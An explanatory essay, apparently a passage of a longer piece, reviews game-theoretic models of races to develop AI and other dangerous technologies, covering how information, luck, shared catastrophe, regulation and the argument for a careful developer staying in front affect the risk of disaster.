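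The exception is when capabilities are private and matter a lot, in which case adding teams can make disaster less likely. Each team takes less care when it has more rivals, but only weak teams take large risks, and a weak team is less likely to win against four rivals than against one. With *e* at 0.5 and µ at 5, going from two teams to five lowers the chance of disaster from 3% to 1.3%. With µ at 2, where capability matters less, the same change raises it from 19% to 44%. Armstrong and colleagues conclude that encouraging teams to merge is usually the better policy.

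### Why knowing more can be dangerous

The teams are safest when they don't know anyone's capability, including their own. Take two teams with *e* at 1 and µ at 2, who would both take complete precautions if they knew nothing. Suppose one of them learns that its capability is only 0.5. If both teams stay completely safe, it will win 25% of the time. Lowering its own safety to 0.75 would raise its chance of winning to 37.5% and its expected payoff from 0.25 to about 0.28. A team that learned its capability was 1.5 would rather stay completely safe, but it now has to worry about losing to a weaker team that has cut corners. In equilibrium, the weak team's safety falls to 0.25 and the strong team's to 0.75.

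Learning about rivals can add to the danger. When capabilities are private, the risk is high only if the winner is weak, which means all the teams must be weak. When capabilities are public, the risk is high if the second team is close behind the first. If µ is large, this is much more likely than all the teams being weak. With two teams, *e* at 1 and µ at 10, the chance of disaster is 1.3% if capabilities are private and 9.7% if they are public.

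If enmity is low and risk-taking matters more than ability, it is safer for teams to know each other's capabilities. With two teams, *e* at 0.1 and µ at 0.5, the chance of disaster is 70% if capabilities are private and 19% if they are public. A weak team that hardly minds losing will let a stronger and more careful team win, but only if it knows that team exists. If it doesn't know, each team goes just fast enough to beat a weaker team that would take even less care. With *e* at 0.5, public capabilities are safer when µ is below about 1.67, and private capabilities are safer above that.

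Armstrong and colleagues therefore suggest encouraging teams to share information about their capabilities in some races and to keep it secret in others, though they warn that secrecy can make agreements harder to reach. This advice is hard to follow because nobody has measured µ or *e* for a real race. When Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2016) published the model in a journal, they said its lessons depend on the results holding in more realistic models.

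### Races that depend on luck

In the original model by Armstrong and colleagues, the team with the highest score always wins. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) adds luck to a race between two states. A state whose score is higher by *d* wins with probability 1/(1 + exp(−*md*)), where *m* is the decisiveness of the race. If *m* is 0, each state has a 50% chance of winning whatever it does. If *m* is 6, a lead of 0.1 gives a 65% chance of winning, and a lead of 0.5 gives 95%. As *m* grows without limit, the results approach those of the original model.

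Luck generally makes a race safer, because a state has less reason to cut corners when doing so barely improves its chances. In many races, it also reverses the effect of making capabilities public. When states can see that a race is close, they are very tempted to cut safety slightly if that is sure to decide the winner, but much less tempted once chance is involved. Weak states that can't see their rivals' capabilities reduce their risk-taking more slowly as luck matters more. In an example with *e* at 0.9, Emery-Xu and colleagues find that public information is the more dangerous kind only when *m* is above about 6. Knowing nothing remains at least as safe as knowing only one's own capability. So knowing about rivals raises the risk mainly in races where a small lead is nearly certain to win.

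Emery-Xu and colleagues expect a race to become more decisive as the goal gets closer. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of the uranium needed for a bomb ranged from a pound to 44 tons, and physicists in rival countries were still publishing their work on fission. American scientists began to conceal their results as a bomb came to seem achievable. In 1945, the United States tested one although some of its physicists still worried that it might ignite the atmosphere. This history fits the theory, but a project that looks feasible attracts more money and secrecy for many other reasons.

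Emery-Xu and colleagues' examples of how information affects races are less convincing. In 1957 the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev boasted that his factories were turning out missiles "like sausages". The United States believed it was far behind and built missiles quickly. Emery-Xu and colleagues see this as a case of a state taking risks because it didn't know its rival's true position. But the United States learned in 1961 that it had 40 missiles and the Soviet Union had 4, and it still went on to have more than 1,000 by 1965. They also cite the Soviet launch of the satellite Sputnik as a public demonstration that set off a close race. The Americans did hurry, and launched a satellite four months later, but a failed satellite launch would not have been a global disaster.

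### When losers can cause disasters too

Another assumption of the model is that only the winner can cause a disaster. In practice, a company that finishes second may still release its product, and either side may have an accident during testing. Emery-Xu and colleagues therefore let overall safety be a weighted average of the winner's and the loser's. If neither state knows its own or its rival's capability, and the safety of both counts equally, two states at maximum enmity (*e* = 1) with µ = 2 each choose a safety of 0.5, and the chance of disaster rises from 0 to 50%. They take less care because half of the benefit of a state's care now comes when its rival wins, and a state at maximum enmity puts no value on that benefit.

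The result depends on taking an average. If each system can cause a disaster on its own, the dangers add up, and holding back removes one of them even if the rival carries on. In a comment on *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a blog post about the United States and China, its author points out that pausing can then be a state's best choice whatever its rival does. Suppose losing is as bad as winning is good, and a disaster is nine times as bad as losing. On the post's other assumptions, a state should pause once each system has more than about an 11% chance of causing a disaster.

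Polborn (2025), in *Competitive development of dangerous technologies*, assumes that every player ends up with a product and that the least restrained player determines the danger for all. A player that is more careful than the others reduces its own chance of winning without making anyone safer. In equilibrium, all players therefore show the same restraint, and the one that values winning most sets the level. If a small technical advantage is decisive enough, they abandon restraint completely, even if winning is worth very little to any of them compared with survival.

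Polborn finds that a race is most dangerous with two rivals. A player's incentive to take slightly more risk is proportional to (*N* − 1)/*N*², where *N* is the number of players. This fraction is 0.25 with two players and 0.16 with five, because a small advantage is less likely to change the winner in a larger field. But a player with more rivals is less likely to win, so it has less to lose in a catastrophe. By Polborn's formula, a third player makes the race safer only if the value of winning is less than the harm from a catastrophe.

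In a later model of firms racing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), or AI that can match people at a wide range of mental work, more competitors make the race more dangerous. In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, by Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), firms divide limited resources between speed and safety. When the same total resources are split among more firms, the firms put a larger share into speed. Beyond a critical number of firms, they all race even though reaching AGI has a negative expected value for them. Dziuda explains in a UChicago Harris article (2026) that a firm would suffer from a rival's catastrophe anyway, so it may as well try to win. Giving every firm more resources always speeds up the race, but it makes AGI safer when there are few firms and more dangerous when there are many.

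### How much of the danger comes from the prize

In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, Gan (2026) tries to separate the effect of the prize from the effect of the risk each competitor imposes on the others. In the model, three laboratories each choose how much of their computing power to spend on making AI more capable. The amount of safety research is fixed, but slower AI development gives it more time to produce results. In Gan's main scenario, competing laboratories take 18 months to get from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field, with a 75% chance of catastrophe. If they chose a single pace to maximise their joint payoff, they would take 69 months, with a 4% chance of catastrophe.

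The prize explains an average of 65% of the difference in risk, and the externality explains the rest. Gan takes an average because the shares depend on which is removed first. If the competing laboratories' chance of catastrophe is 25% instead of 75%, the prize explains 44%. These figures depend heavily on how fast Gan assumes laboratories would race. He set the strength of the contest so that they would spend half their computing power on capability research, which means the prize accounts for whatever speed the other forces don't explain.

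Gan's model also shows why sharing research differs from revealing who is ahead. If every laboratory published its findings immediately, none could get ahead, so none would gain by hurrying, and all would slow to the joint pace. In the model of Armstrong and colleagues, a team may learn that a rival is close behind, but it still has a prize to defend. Gan notes that real releases come late and leave some research out, so they would do less to slow a race.

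*Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that supporters of racing may overestimate the benefits of winning. If a loser could catch up later or share in the gains, enmity would be lower and every version of the model would predict more care. But racers act on their beliefs about the prize, so a mistaken belief that winning would be decisive is as dangerous as a correct one.

### When care makes a product better

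A common objection is that safety doesn't always slow a company down. Customers pay for cars with airbags, and an AI system that reliably follows instructions is easier to sell than one that doesn't. A company known for accidents may also lose business. In the model, these incentives would set a minimum safety level. If precautions up to a level of 0.6 improved the product as much as they delayed it, no team would gain by going below 0.6, and teams would compete only by cutting precautions above that level. How much this helps depends on which precautions customers reward. Customers can notice everyday errors, but they can't easily judge whether a company has guarded against a disaster that has never happened.

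Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022), in *Safety Not Guaranteed*, accept that a weapon's effectiveness and safety sometimes go together, but think serious trade-offs are common enough to matter. In their model, two states gradually learn more about a technology. At each stage, a state can wait, deploy the most powerful version it can build, or deploy a weaker version it understands better. The first to deploy successfully wins.

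In Stafford and colleagues' model, making a technology safer can make a disaster more likely. When enmity is 0.3, both states deploy their most powerful version at every stage if each attempt has less than about a 17% chance of causing a disaster. Between 17% and 20%, the state that is behind waits. Above 20%, the leader waits too. Reducing the danger from 21% to 16% would therefore make each attempt safer but lead both states to deploy at every stage. Further reductions would make a disaster less likely, because the states would already be deploying at every stage. The researchers suggest that partial improvements to autonomous weapons could have this effect if they persuaded governments to remove human control too early.

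Safety research is more likely to help when enmity is high, because the states may already be deploying their most dangerous versions. The increase occurs only around the points where a state changes its decision, so the result is not a general argument against such research. Stafford and colleagues assume throughout that the states settle on the least dangerous equilibrium available, so real races could be worse.

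Stafford and colleagues also find that a tie can be safer than a race with a clear leader. In the model of Armstrong and colleagues, the worst case is when rivals know they are tied, because the leader has no margin and takes no precautions. But Stafford and colleagues allow a state that is behind to deploy a crude technology immediately and win by luck. It will gamble if it hates losing and its technology is good enough to have a chance. If it catches up, it can get the same performance from technology it understands better, so it has less reason to gamble. A state that is hopelessly behind will usually give up. Roussel and colleagues find a similar danger in their model, where a leader may pause for fear of a catastrophe while its rival races to overtake it.

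Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026) show in *AI Safety and Competition* that competing firms may release AI too early because they want the advantage of being first, but may also delay release so that they can learn from a rival's experience. Releasing too early is more likely when the firms' technologies are similar.

### Unequal stakes and unknown dangers

Armstrong and colleagues assume that all teams have the same enmity and would lose equally in a disaster. Emery-Xu and colleagues instead suppose that democracies mind disasters more than autocracies do. In their model, a democracy takes less care when racing an autocracy than when racing another democracy, because the autocracy is more willing to cut corners.

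Real teams also don't know how much danger a given precaution removes. Polborn writes that before the first atomic test, the physicist Arthur Compton was prepared to stop the project if the chance of destroying the world exceeded about three in a million, and that calculations put it slightly lower. Polborn calls such precision "pure fantasy" because the real uncertainty was whether the physicists had used the right theory. A later hydrogen bomb explosion was two and a half times as large as predicted because the designers had wrongly assumed that one ingredient would be inert.

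The teams in the original model also choose their safety only once. A real company can become more careful as its systems become more powerful, or slow down when a rival does. The value of information may then be quite different, because a company can respond to a rival's restraint only if it can see it. Gan reports that in Fudenberg and Koh's model, where firms can change speed at any time, pacing is harder to sustain if capabilities are hidden.

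## Races with many rounds and races to move first

Han, Pereira and colleagues (2019), in *To regulate or not*, divide a race into many rounds, so that a team can respond to what its rival has done. Two teams work towards a goal *W* steps away, and in each round a team plays either Safe or Unsafe. Safe play costs *c* and moves the team forward one step. Unsafe play costs nothing and moves it forward *s* steps, where *s* is greater than 1. Each round, the teams also split a benefit *b* from selling what they have built so far, in proportion to their speed. The first team to finish wins a much larger prize, *B*, which the teams share if they tie.

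In the original model, a team that plays Unsafe may also be found out and earn nothing that round. *Mediating artificial intelligence developments through negative and positive incentives* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2020) leaves this out, which gives the following payoffs for one round. The numbers are for *b* = 4, *c* = 1 and *s* = 1.5.

| Payoff to one team in one round | Rival plays Safe | Rival plays Unsafe |
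|---|---|---|
| It plays Safe | −*c* + *b*/2 = 1 | −*c* + *b*/(*s* + 1) = 0.6 |
| It plays Unsafe | *sb*/(*s* + 1) = 2.4 | *b*/2 = 2 |

In a single round, Unsafe play earns 1.4 more than Safe play whatever the rival does, and two unsafe teams earn twice as much as two safe ones. But a team that has always played Unsafe later faces a probability *p* of a disaster that wipes out everything it has earned, including the prize. A team that plays Unsafe half the time runs half that risk.

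Over a whole race, the prize matters far more than the sales. Suppose *B* is 10,000, the goal is 100 steps away and *p* is 60%. The table gives each team's average payoff per round, after allowing for disasters.

| Average payoff to one team, *p* = 60% | Rival is always safe | Rival is always unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| It is always safe | 51 | 0.6 |
| It is always unsafe | 61 | 31 |

This is a prisoner's dilemma, because an unsafe team finishes first and takes the whole prize from a safe one.

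### How unsafe play spreads

Han and colleagues use evolutionary game theory, which studies how strategies spread through a population when successful ones gain followers. They don't assume that teams work out their best strategy. In their simulations, 100 teams race each other in pairs. From time to time, one team compares its average payoff with another's and copies the other's strategy with probability 1/(1 + exp(−β*d*)), where *d* is how much more the other team earns and β is how strongly teams respond to success. With β at 0.1, a team has about an 88% chance of copying one that earns 20 more. Occasionally a team tries a strategy at random, which lets new behaviour appear.

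If such experiments are rare, nearly all the teams use the same strategy most of the time, and the outcome depends on which strategy can more easily take over from the other. In a large population, the strategy that earns more on average against an even mix of both takes over more easily. In the example, safe teams average about 26 against that mix and unsafe teams about 46, so unsafe play spreads. A company that thinks its rival is equally likely to be safe or unsafe would make the same comparison, so the result doesn't depend entirely on teams imitating each other.

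When the prize is so large that the other payoffs don't matter, safe play spreads only if *p* is above 1 − 1/(3*s*). But two safe teams do better than two unsafe ones whenever *p* is above 1 − 1/*s*. With *s* at 1.5, these thresholds are 78% and 33%. Han and colleagues call the range between them the dilemma zone, where unsafe play spreads although all the teams would be better off if they all played safe. In the upper part of this zone, above about 67%, the race is an assurance game, so trust could help.

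Adding teams widens the dilemma zone, because one unsafe team is enough to deprive all the safe ones of the prize. With five teams, the upper threshold rises from 78% to 94%, while the lower one stays at 33%.

Han and colleagues also include a conditional strategy, which starts with Safe and then copies the rival's last move. Reciprocity like this often sustains cooperation in repeated games, but it achieves little in a short race. By the time a conditional team responds, its unsafe rival is already ahead and will win even if both then move at the same speed.

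### When rules help and when they suppress useful risks

In the dilemma zone, requiring every team to play Safe would leave them all better off. At higher risks, safe play spreads without a rule, while at lower risks, Han and colleagues find that such a rule would do harm. With *p* at 20%, two unsafe teams average about 62 each and two safe teams 51, so requiring safety would lower their payoff by about a sixth. They therefore warn against imposing rules without first finding out how large the risk is. In their 2020 paper, they extend the warning to safe teams that punish unsafe ones.

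This result depends heavily on measuring payoffs per round. Two unsafe teams cover 100 steps in about 67 rounds, so they win the same prize in two-thirds of the time, which makes it worth one and a half times as much per round. In total, two safe teams earn 5,100 each, and two unsafe teams earn 5,133 each before allowing for disasters. If the teams cared only about these totals, unsafe play would leave them worse off at any risk above about 0.6%. Speed can be worth a lot, as with a vaccine during an epidemic, but the case for tolerating risk is much weaker if the prize would be just as valuable later.

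A very long race can have the opposite problem, with teams being too careful. If the goal is a million steps away, the prize adds almost nothing to the average round, so sales matter most. With the payoffs above, two unsafe teams then do better than two safe ones as long as *p* is below 50%, but the conditional strategy can displace unsafe play once *p* is above 25%. Han and colleagues would encourage risk-taking when *p* is between these figures.

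Part of this gap arises because the payoffs give a conditional team no risk of disaster against an unsafe rival, even though it plays Unsafe in every round but the first. If it faced the same risk as its rival, it would displace unsafe play only when that risk was above 50%, which is exactly where safety becomes better for everyone.

Monitoring can also make teams too careful, with or without the conditional strategy. If an unsafe team has a 50% chance of being found out each round, safe play spreads in a long race however small the risk of disaster, *p*. Yet two unsafe teams earn more than two safe ones when *p* is below 33%, so Han and colleagues conclude that less monitoring would be better in such cases. In a short race, monitoring makes little difference, because losing a few rounds of sales matters much less than winning the prize.

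### Unequal teams

In the original model, every team is equally likely to meet every other. In *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings*, Cimpeanu, Santos and colleagues (2020) place the teams in networks, where each team races and imitates only its neighbours. A grid in which every team has four neighbours gives almost the same results as the original model. But unsafe play becomes much less common in short races when a few teams, called hubs, have many more connections than the rest.

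A team's success is its total earnings from all its races, so hubs earn the most and their neighbours tend to copy them. In the example above, a safe hub whose neighbours have copied it earns 51 from each race, while an unsafe hub in the same position earns 31. Well-connected teams therefore have more to gain from being safe. When Cimpeanu and colleagues divided each team's total by its number of connections, the benefit of the network largely disappeared.

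They also made some of the best-connected teams always play safe. In a short race, a small number of these teams greatly reduced unsafe play across the network. In a long race, one such team out of 1,000 was usually enough to make the whole population safe, even where taking risks would have been better for everyone. This suggests that regulators could concentrate on a few influential companies. But the result is less relevant to a handful of leading AI companies that all compete directly, because there is no large population of smaller companies imitating them.

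### Who pays for a disaster

In the main version of the repeated race, a disaster harms only the team that took the risk. Cimpeanu and colleagues keep this assumption. An unsafe team can still beat a safe rival to the prize.

When Han and colleagues say that a rule would lower social welfare, they mean the average payoff of the racing teams. In the example with a 20% risk, the teams gain from being unsafe, but if a disaster also harmed the public by as much as the prize is worth, the expected harm would be greater than that gain. Their warning about over-regulation is therefore more convincing for a company that risks the failure of its own product than for one that risks a catastrophe. The 2020 paper argues that AI risk falls more on individual developers or users than on everyone collectively, but users don't decide whether to skip the precautions.

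Han and colleagues also test a version in which the safe rival loses some or all of its earnings in a disaster. In a short race, the thresholds stay the same because a safe team that loses to an unsafe one has earned only 0.6 per round, whereas half the prize would have been worth 50. In a long race, the safe team has more to lose, and sharing the disaster makes unsafe play more common because being careful gives less protection. Neither version allows a team to lose more than it has earned from the race, as it would in a war or an economic collapse.

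### Why a shared catastrophe may not slow a race

Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, makes both players bear the full loss, whoever causes it. Two players are racing to deploy AGI, and the first to do so ends the race. Deployment costs the leader *I*. With probability *p* it causes a catastrophe that costs each player *D*, and otherwise the leader gains *V*. In the simplest case the follower gains nothing, so the payoffs are

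Leader: (1 − *p*)*V* − *pD* − *I*

Follower: −*pD*

Each player compares leading with following. The expected loss, *pD*, is the same in both cases, so leading is better whenever *V* is above *I*/(1 − *p*), however large *D* is.

For example, let *I* be 8, *p* be 20%, *D* be 100 and *V* be 20. The leader can expect 16 − 20 − 8 = −12 and the follower −20. Both expect to lose, but the leader loses less, so each would rather deploy first if it expects the other to deploy. If *D* doubles to 200, the payoffs become −32 and −40, and leading is still better by 8.

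With *D* at 100, a player prefers leading to following once *V* passes 10, but the leader's expected payoff from deployment is positive only when *V* is above 35. Tan calls the range from 10 to 35 the "suicide region". For the two players together, deployment is worthwhile only when *V* is above 60, because both bear the loss. Doubling *D* leaves the region's lower end at 10 but raises its upper end from 35 to 60. Tan concludes that a worse catastrophe widens the range in which players race against their own interests. Tan also predicts that a limited AI disaster would not slow the race unless it led to changes in the payoffs, such as liability or sharing the prize.

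The calculation is correct, but it compares leading only with following. Both players might instead hold back, in which case neither loses anything. The next table adds this possibility to the example. If both try to deploy, each is equally likely to be first.

| Payoff to one player, *V* = 20, *D* = 100 | Rival waits | Rival deploys |
|---|---|---|
| It waits | 0 | −20 |
| It deploys | −12 | −16 |

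This is an assurance game, so neither player has a reason to break an agreement to wait. The same is true throughout the suicide region, because deploying there has a negative payoff even for the leader. When a larger *D* widens this region, it also widens the range in which mutual restraint is stable.

When *D* is larger, a player also needs less trust in its rival to justify waiting. With *D* at 100, a player should wait if it thinks there is more than a 25% chance that its rival will wait too. With *D* at 200, that threshold falls to 11%. A frightening accident could therefore slow a race if it made both players more worried about catastrophe without making either much more certain that the other would go ahead.

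Tan acknowledges models in which a large shared loss makes restraint stable, citing RAND's *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* as one. He replies that they describe the choice before a race begins, whereas he describes a race already under way, in which each player assumes its rival is accelerating. His comparison with nuclear weapons shows how much depends on this assumption. His formula for a nuclear standoff differs from the one for the AI race only in what happens to a player that waits. A country that doesn't strike first can expect to survive, so a more destructive war does deter it. With the numbers above, it would strike only if victory were worth more than 35, which is also the top of the suicide region.

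### When caution makes everyone safer

Even if a rival is certain to deploy, the loss cancels out only if the chance of catastrophe is the same whoever goes first. The chance may differ, because a rival that no longer fears being overtaken might spend longer on testing. Tan assumes that more time for safety research makes AGI safer, but he compares the leader and the follower as if deployment happened at the same time in both cases.

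Suppose that the player in the example expects a 20% chance of catastrophe if it deploys now, but only 10% if it lets its rival go first. Its expected loss is then 12 if it leads and 10 if it follows, so it should hold back. In general, it should hold back if doing so would reduce the chance of catastrophe by more than 8 percentage points. This threshold falls as the catastrophe gets larger, to 4 points with *D* at 200 and less than 1 point with *D* at 1,000.

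Such a difference can also speed up the race. Tan considers a player who believes its own AGI would be safer than its rival's. With *D* at 100, a player that expects a 20% chance of catastrophe from its own system and 25% from its rival's prefers to lead once *V* is above 3.75, rather than above 10. A larger *D* now makes it more eager to deploy. If each player believes its own system is the safer one, at least one is wrong, but both hurry because they fear catastrophe.

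Several other models make a catastrophe fall on everyone, but they differ in what one actor can do about it.

| Model | Who bears the loss | What one actor achieves by being more careful |
|---|---|---|
| Han and colleagues, main version | The team that took the risk | Protects itself |
| Tan | Both players | Nothing, if its rival is equally likely to cause a catastrophe |
| Polborn | All players | Nothing, unless it was the least careful |
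| Fudenberg and Koh | Both firms | Less danger for both, if it is in the lead |
| Gan | All laboratories | Less danger for all, though it counts only its own share of the benefit |
| Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues | All firms | A safer AGI if it finishes first, but a lower chance of finishing first |

Polborn's model contains a version of Tan's result. It is always an equilibrium for everyone to be completely reckless, because one player's care achieves nothing when the others are reckless. But more careful equilibria can also exist, because a player who takes more risk than the rest increases the danger to itself. A larger catastrophe, relative to the prize, then weakens the pressure to take slightly more risk. With two players, that pressure falls by about three-quarters if the prize falls from half the size of the loss to a tenth. Polborn notes that if the players moved one after another,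 only the best of these equilibria would remain.

In Fudenberg and Koh's model, the danger depends on how far the more advanced firm is ahead of safety research, so a leader can reduce it by pausing. In one example, safety research advances at half the firms' top speed. The firms may then either race or pace at intermediate levels of risk, equivalent to a constant disaster rate of 0.5 to 1 per unit of time. Above that range, a leader would gain by pausing even against a rival that always races.

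With a rate of 0.9, a leader whose rival will race whatever happens gets 0.345 from racing and 0.340 from slowing down until the rival catches up, so it races. If the rival would slow down after catching up, the leader does better by slowing down too. The firms can also sustain a safe pace by threatening to race forever if either breaks it. This threat works better than the conditional strategy in a short race, because a firm can respond before its rival builds a lead. If the firms can hide their progress, the threat can fail at intermediate levels of danger, but at high levels they can sustain a safe pace however long they can hide it.

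Gan's model lies between these cases, because each laboratory's speed adds to a danger that all of them share. He calculates how much an extra month of delay would have to reduce the cumulative hazard (the monthly risk of catastrophe added up over the race) before a laboratory would accept the delay. Three laboratories deciding together would accept it for a reduction of 0.0025, enough to make up for receiving their profits later. A laboratory deciding alone would still delay to reduce the risk of catastrophe, but only for a reduction of 0.083, or 33 times as much. It requires 0.005 more because it ignores the danger it imposes on the other two, and another 0.075 because it would lose ground in the contest for the prize.

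In the model of Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, firms behave as in Tan's suicide region only when the number of competitors is above the critical number. So a shared catastrophe alone is not enough to make firms race towards something they expect to harm them.

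## The case for a careful actor staying in front

In Tan's model, a player that is certain its rival will deploy can't reduce the danger by waiting. Some AI developers argue that waiting would increase it. If less careful rivals will build a dangerous technology anyway, a careful actor that steps aside lets one of them go first without preventing the risk. Even people who don't want the prize and wish that nobody were racing may therefore think the careful actor should try to win.

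Leaving the race could also make safety research harder. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, calls current models an almost endless source of insight into what can go wrong with AI. He compares studying these risks on 2023 models to researching human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. If Anthropic stopped building advanced models, it would depend on its rivals for access to them. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) adds that well-directed AI systems are likely to be among the best defences against AI that other people build carelessly or misuse.

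### A break-even calculation

Suppose, using invented numbers, that the chance of a disaster is 5% if the careful actor finishes first, 15% if a careless rival does, and zero if everyone stops. The careful actor is sure to win if it stays in the race. If it pauses unilaterally, its rivals also stop with probability *r*.

Staying in front carries a 5% risk of disaster. Pausing carries a risk of 15(1 − *r*)%, where *r* is the probability that the rivals stop too, so pausing is safer only if *r* is above two thirds. If the rivals are as likely as not to stop, the risk from pausing is 7.5%, and the careful actor should carry on.

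Competition may also make the careful actor less careful. If staying in the race raises its own risk from 5% to 10%, pausing is safer once *r* is above one third. The threshold falls again if the careful actor might lose. Let *w* be its chance of winning if it stays, *a* the risk if it wins and *b* the risk if a careless rival wins. Pausing is then safer when

*r* > *w*(1 − *a*/*b*)

| How likely rivals must be to stop for pausing to be safer (*b* = 15%) | Careful actor's own risk is 5% | Careful actor's own risk is 10% |
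|---|---|---|
| It is certain to win if it stays | 67% | 33% |
| It has an even chance of winning | 33% | 17% |

The formula uses only the ratio of the two risks, so the careful actor doesn't have to be safe. A company with a 30% chance of causing a disaster could use the same argument if its rival's chance were 90%. The calculation leaves out the benefits of AI and who would control it, which supporters of staying in front consider very important. It also leaves out a point against their case, which is that a careful company entering a race adds a competitor. In most versions of the model by Armstrong and colleagues, an extra team makes a disaster more likely.

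### The race to the top

The calculation treats the careless rival's risk as fixed, which Amodei thinks is a mistake. He rejects the idea that building AI is like rolling dice with a set probability of disaster, and says a careful company can make its rivals more careful, a process he calls the race to the top. In November 2026, he wrote that the phrase means showing that responsible practices are possible and using "market-like forces" to spread them, not rushing to build safe AI before others build unsafe AI.

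Amodei's main example is hiring. Anthropic has recruited thousands of candidates, many of whom joined because of some responsible practice. He asks them to tell the companies they turned down that this was the reason. He writes that once a few candidates do, those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. He says customers and the media sometimes have a similar effect. Rivals can also adopt safety methods that Anthropic publishes, and its published analyses of risk can help the public oversee the whole industry.

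Amodei admits a tension in this strategy. A leading company has more influence over its rivals, but being ahead "also accelerates the field". The threshold for pausing depends heavily on the balance between these effects. Suppose the careful company has an even chance of winning, and the risk is 5% if it wins and 15% if its rival does. The threshold is then one third. If the company's example cuts its rival's risk to 10%, the threshold rises to one half. If its presence instead makes the rival hurry, raising the rival's risk to 20%, the threshold falls to one sixth.

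The hiring story is plausible, but it doesn't specify the practices or how much they reduced any risk. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026), the AI commentator Zvi Mowshowitz likes the mechanism but thinks it could mislead other companies about what matters in recruitment, because candidates who want to fit in at Anthropic may praise whatever it is known for. He also objects that Anthropic is running two races, one to the top and one to superintelligence, and drawing its rivals into both. If its safety standards are still far too low for superintelligence, as he believes, the benefits of the first race don't make up for the danger of the second.

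Amodei says the race to the top still works when a company is behind, but less powerfully. In October 2026 he called it "hugely more effective" at the frontier, in a reply to the AI safety advocate Nathan Calvin that *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reproduces. Calvin had criticised Anthropic for, among other things, commenting that "you can't do safety from second place", and Amodei conceded that the company could have handled this better. If a company can influence others from a close second place, it has much less reason to push for first.

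There is better evidence that Anthropic has sped itself up than that it has sped up its rivals. ABC News' *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, group says* (2026) reports that the company was developing its AI twice as quickly as a year earlier. The finding came from METR, an independent evaluator, which attributed most of the increase to Anthropic's own use of AI, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网's *刚刚，Claude 宣布推迟新模型训练，ChatGPT 也开始劝大家别卷了* (2026). Several prominent safety researchers have broken with the company. Nolan's *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (2026) reports that some of them argue it has pushed the wider industry closer to recursive self-improvement, in which AI models build more capable successors. The METR finding doesn't settle this, since rivals might have accelerated anyway.

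### How far a leader can slow down

A leader can pause for less time than its lead and still finish first, whatever its rivals do. The break-even calculation leaves out this option. With a lead of three months, a pause of six weeks leaves it six weeks ahead. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, the leader likewise uses its lead to be safer when all capabilities are public. *The Free World Must Prevail*, part of the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner's 2024 series *Situational Awareness*, makes this case for a large lead over authoritarian states. Aschenbrenner thinks every month of lead matters for safety, because in a tight race each side would abandon caution for fear of the other.

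Amodei applies the same reasoning to countries. In September 2026 he argued that democracies can slow AI only by as much as their companies' lead over those in authoritarian states, above all China. If they slow by more, he warned, Chinese projects that have not slowed "will pull ahead" (Berkowitz, 2026, *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*). His plan for pacing the frontier therefore also includes coordination with China.

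Anthropic has itself tried a short pause, delaying the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, from November 2026 to January 2027, to improve its security and alignment. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei calling the delay "very substantial". By Amodei's account, American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. Six weeks is therefore between about an eighth and a quarter of the lead over China, but could be half the lead over an American rival. Anthropic probably loses less of its lead than that, because it is continuing smaller-scale research that will recover some of the lost time, as 凤凰网 points out. For the same reason, the delay also slows AI by less than six weeks.

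Slowing down and giving up a lead is worthwhile only if developers use the time well. Amodei opposed a pause in 2023 because he didn't see what developers would have done with it. He now thinks an extra year or two of alignment work, before models reach critical levels of capability, could greatly reduce the risk. But a company can give up the same lead only once, and it may not know how big that lead is if its rivals have unreleased models.

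According to Berkowitz, David Sacks, a former official in the Trump administration, was among those who argued after Amodei's September essay that slowing down just lets adversaries with no such qualms catch up. Amodei had once agreed with a similar argument from opponents of American AI laws, telling ChinaTalk it was "absolutely correct" that China would jump ahead if the United States slowed down.

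Sacks's claim is literally true of any delay that adversaries don't match, but whether they would catch up completely depends on how long the delay is. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* puts the American advantage in computing power at tenfold, which it estimates is worth one to two years. It expects the safety rules under discussion to reduce that advantage by perhaps 1–2%. At that rate, a 2% loss would shorten the lead by about three to six days. This is a good reply to people who oppose modest safety rules because they think China would win, but it doesn't justify slowing down by a year or two, which could use up the whole lead.

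A pause may also shorten the lead by less than the length of the pause. Chinese companies can train their models on the outputs of American ones, a technique called distillation, and can steal models or algorithms. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* argues that a slower American industry would give them less to copy or steal, so China would slow down as well. Suppose American companies lead by nine months and spend a year at half speed, while Chinese companies move as fast as the Americans used to. The lead falls to three months. If having less to copy slows the Chinese companies by a quarter, the lead falls only to six months.

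Governments can also try to lengthen the lead. In its essay on AI leadership in 2028, Anthropic argues that democracies already have a substantial advantage in computing power and mainly need to avoid wasting it. Amodei supports controls on exports to China for this reason. Mowshowitz agrees that the United States has other ways to restrain China, and a large enough advantage to take reasonable precautions.

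### Every actor can believe it is the careful one

The argument for staying in front holds only if the actor really is safer than its rivals. If the risks are equal, any chance that rivals would also stop makes pausing safer. Suppose two companies each believe that their own risk of causing a disaster is 5% and their rival's is 15%, when both are actually 10%. If each thinks there is a 50% chance that the other would follow a pause, both will stay in the race. But if they are right about that 50%, a pause by either would cut the chance of disaster from 10% to 5%.

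Relying on a careful actor to stay in front creates a problem similar to the unilateralist's curse. The company that most overestimates its own care has the strongest reason to stay in front, and everyone else bears the consequences if it is wrong. Actors that wrongly believe they are safe can also speed up the race, as they do in Tan's model.

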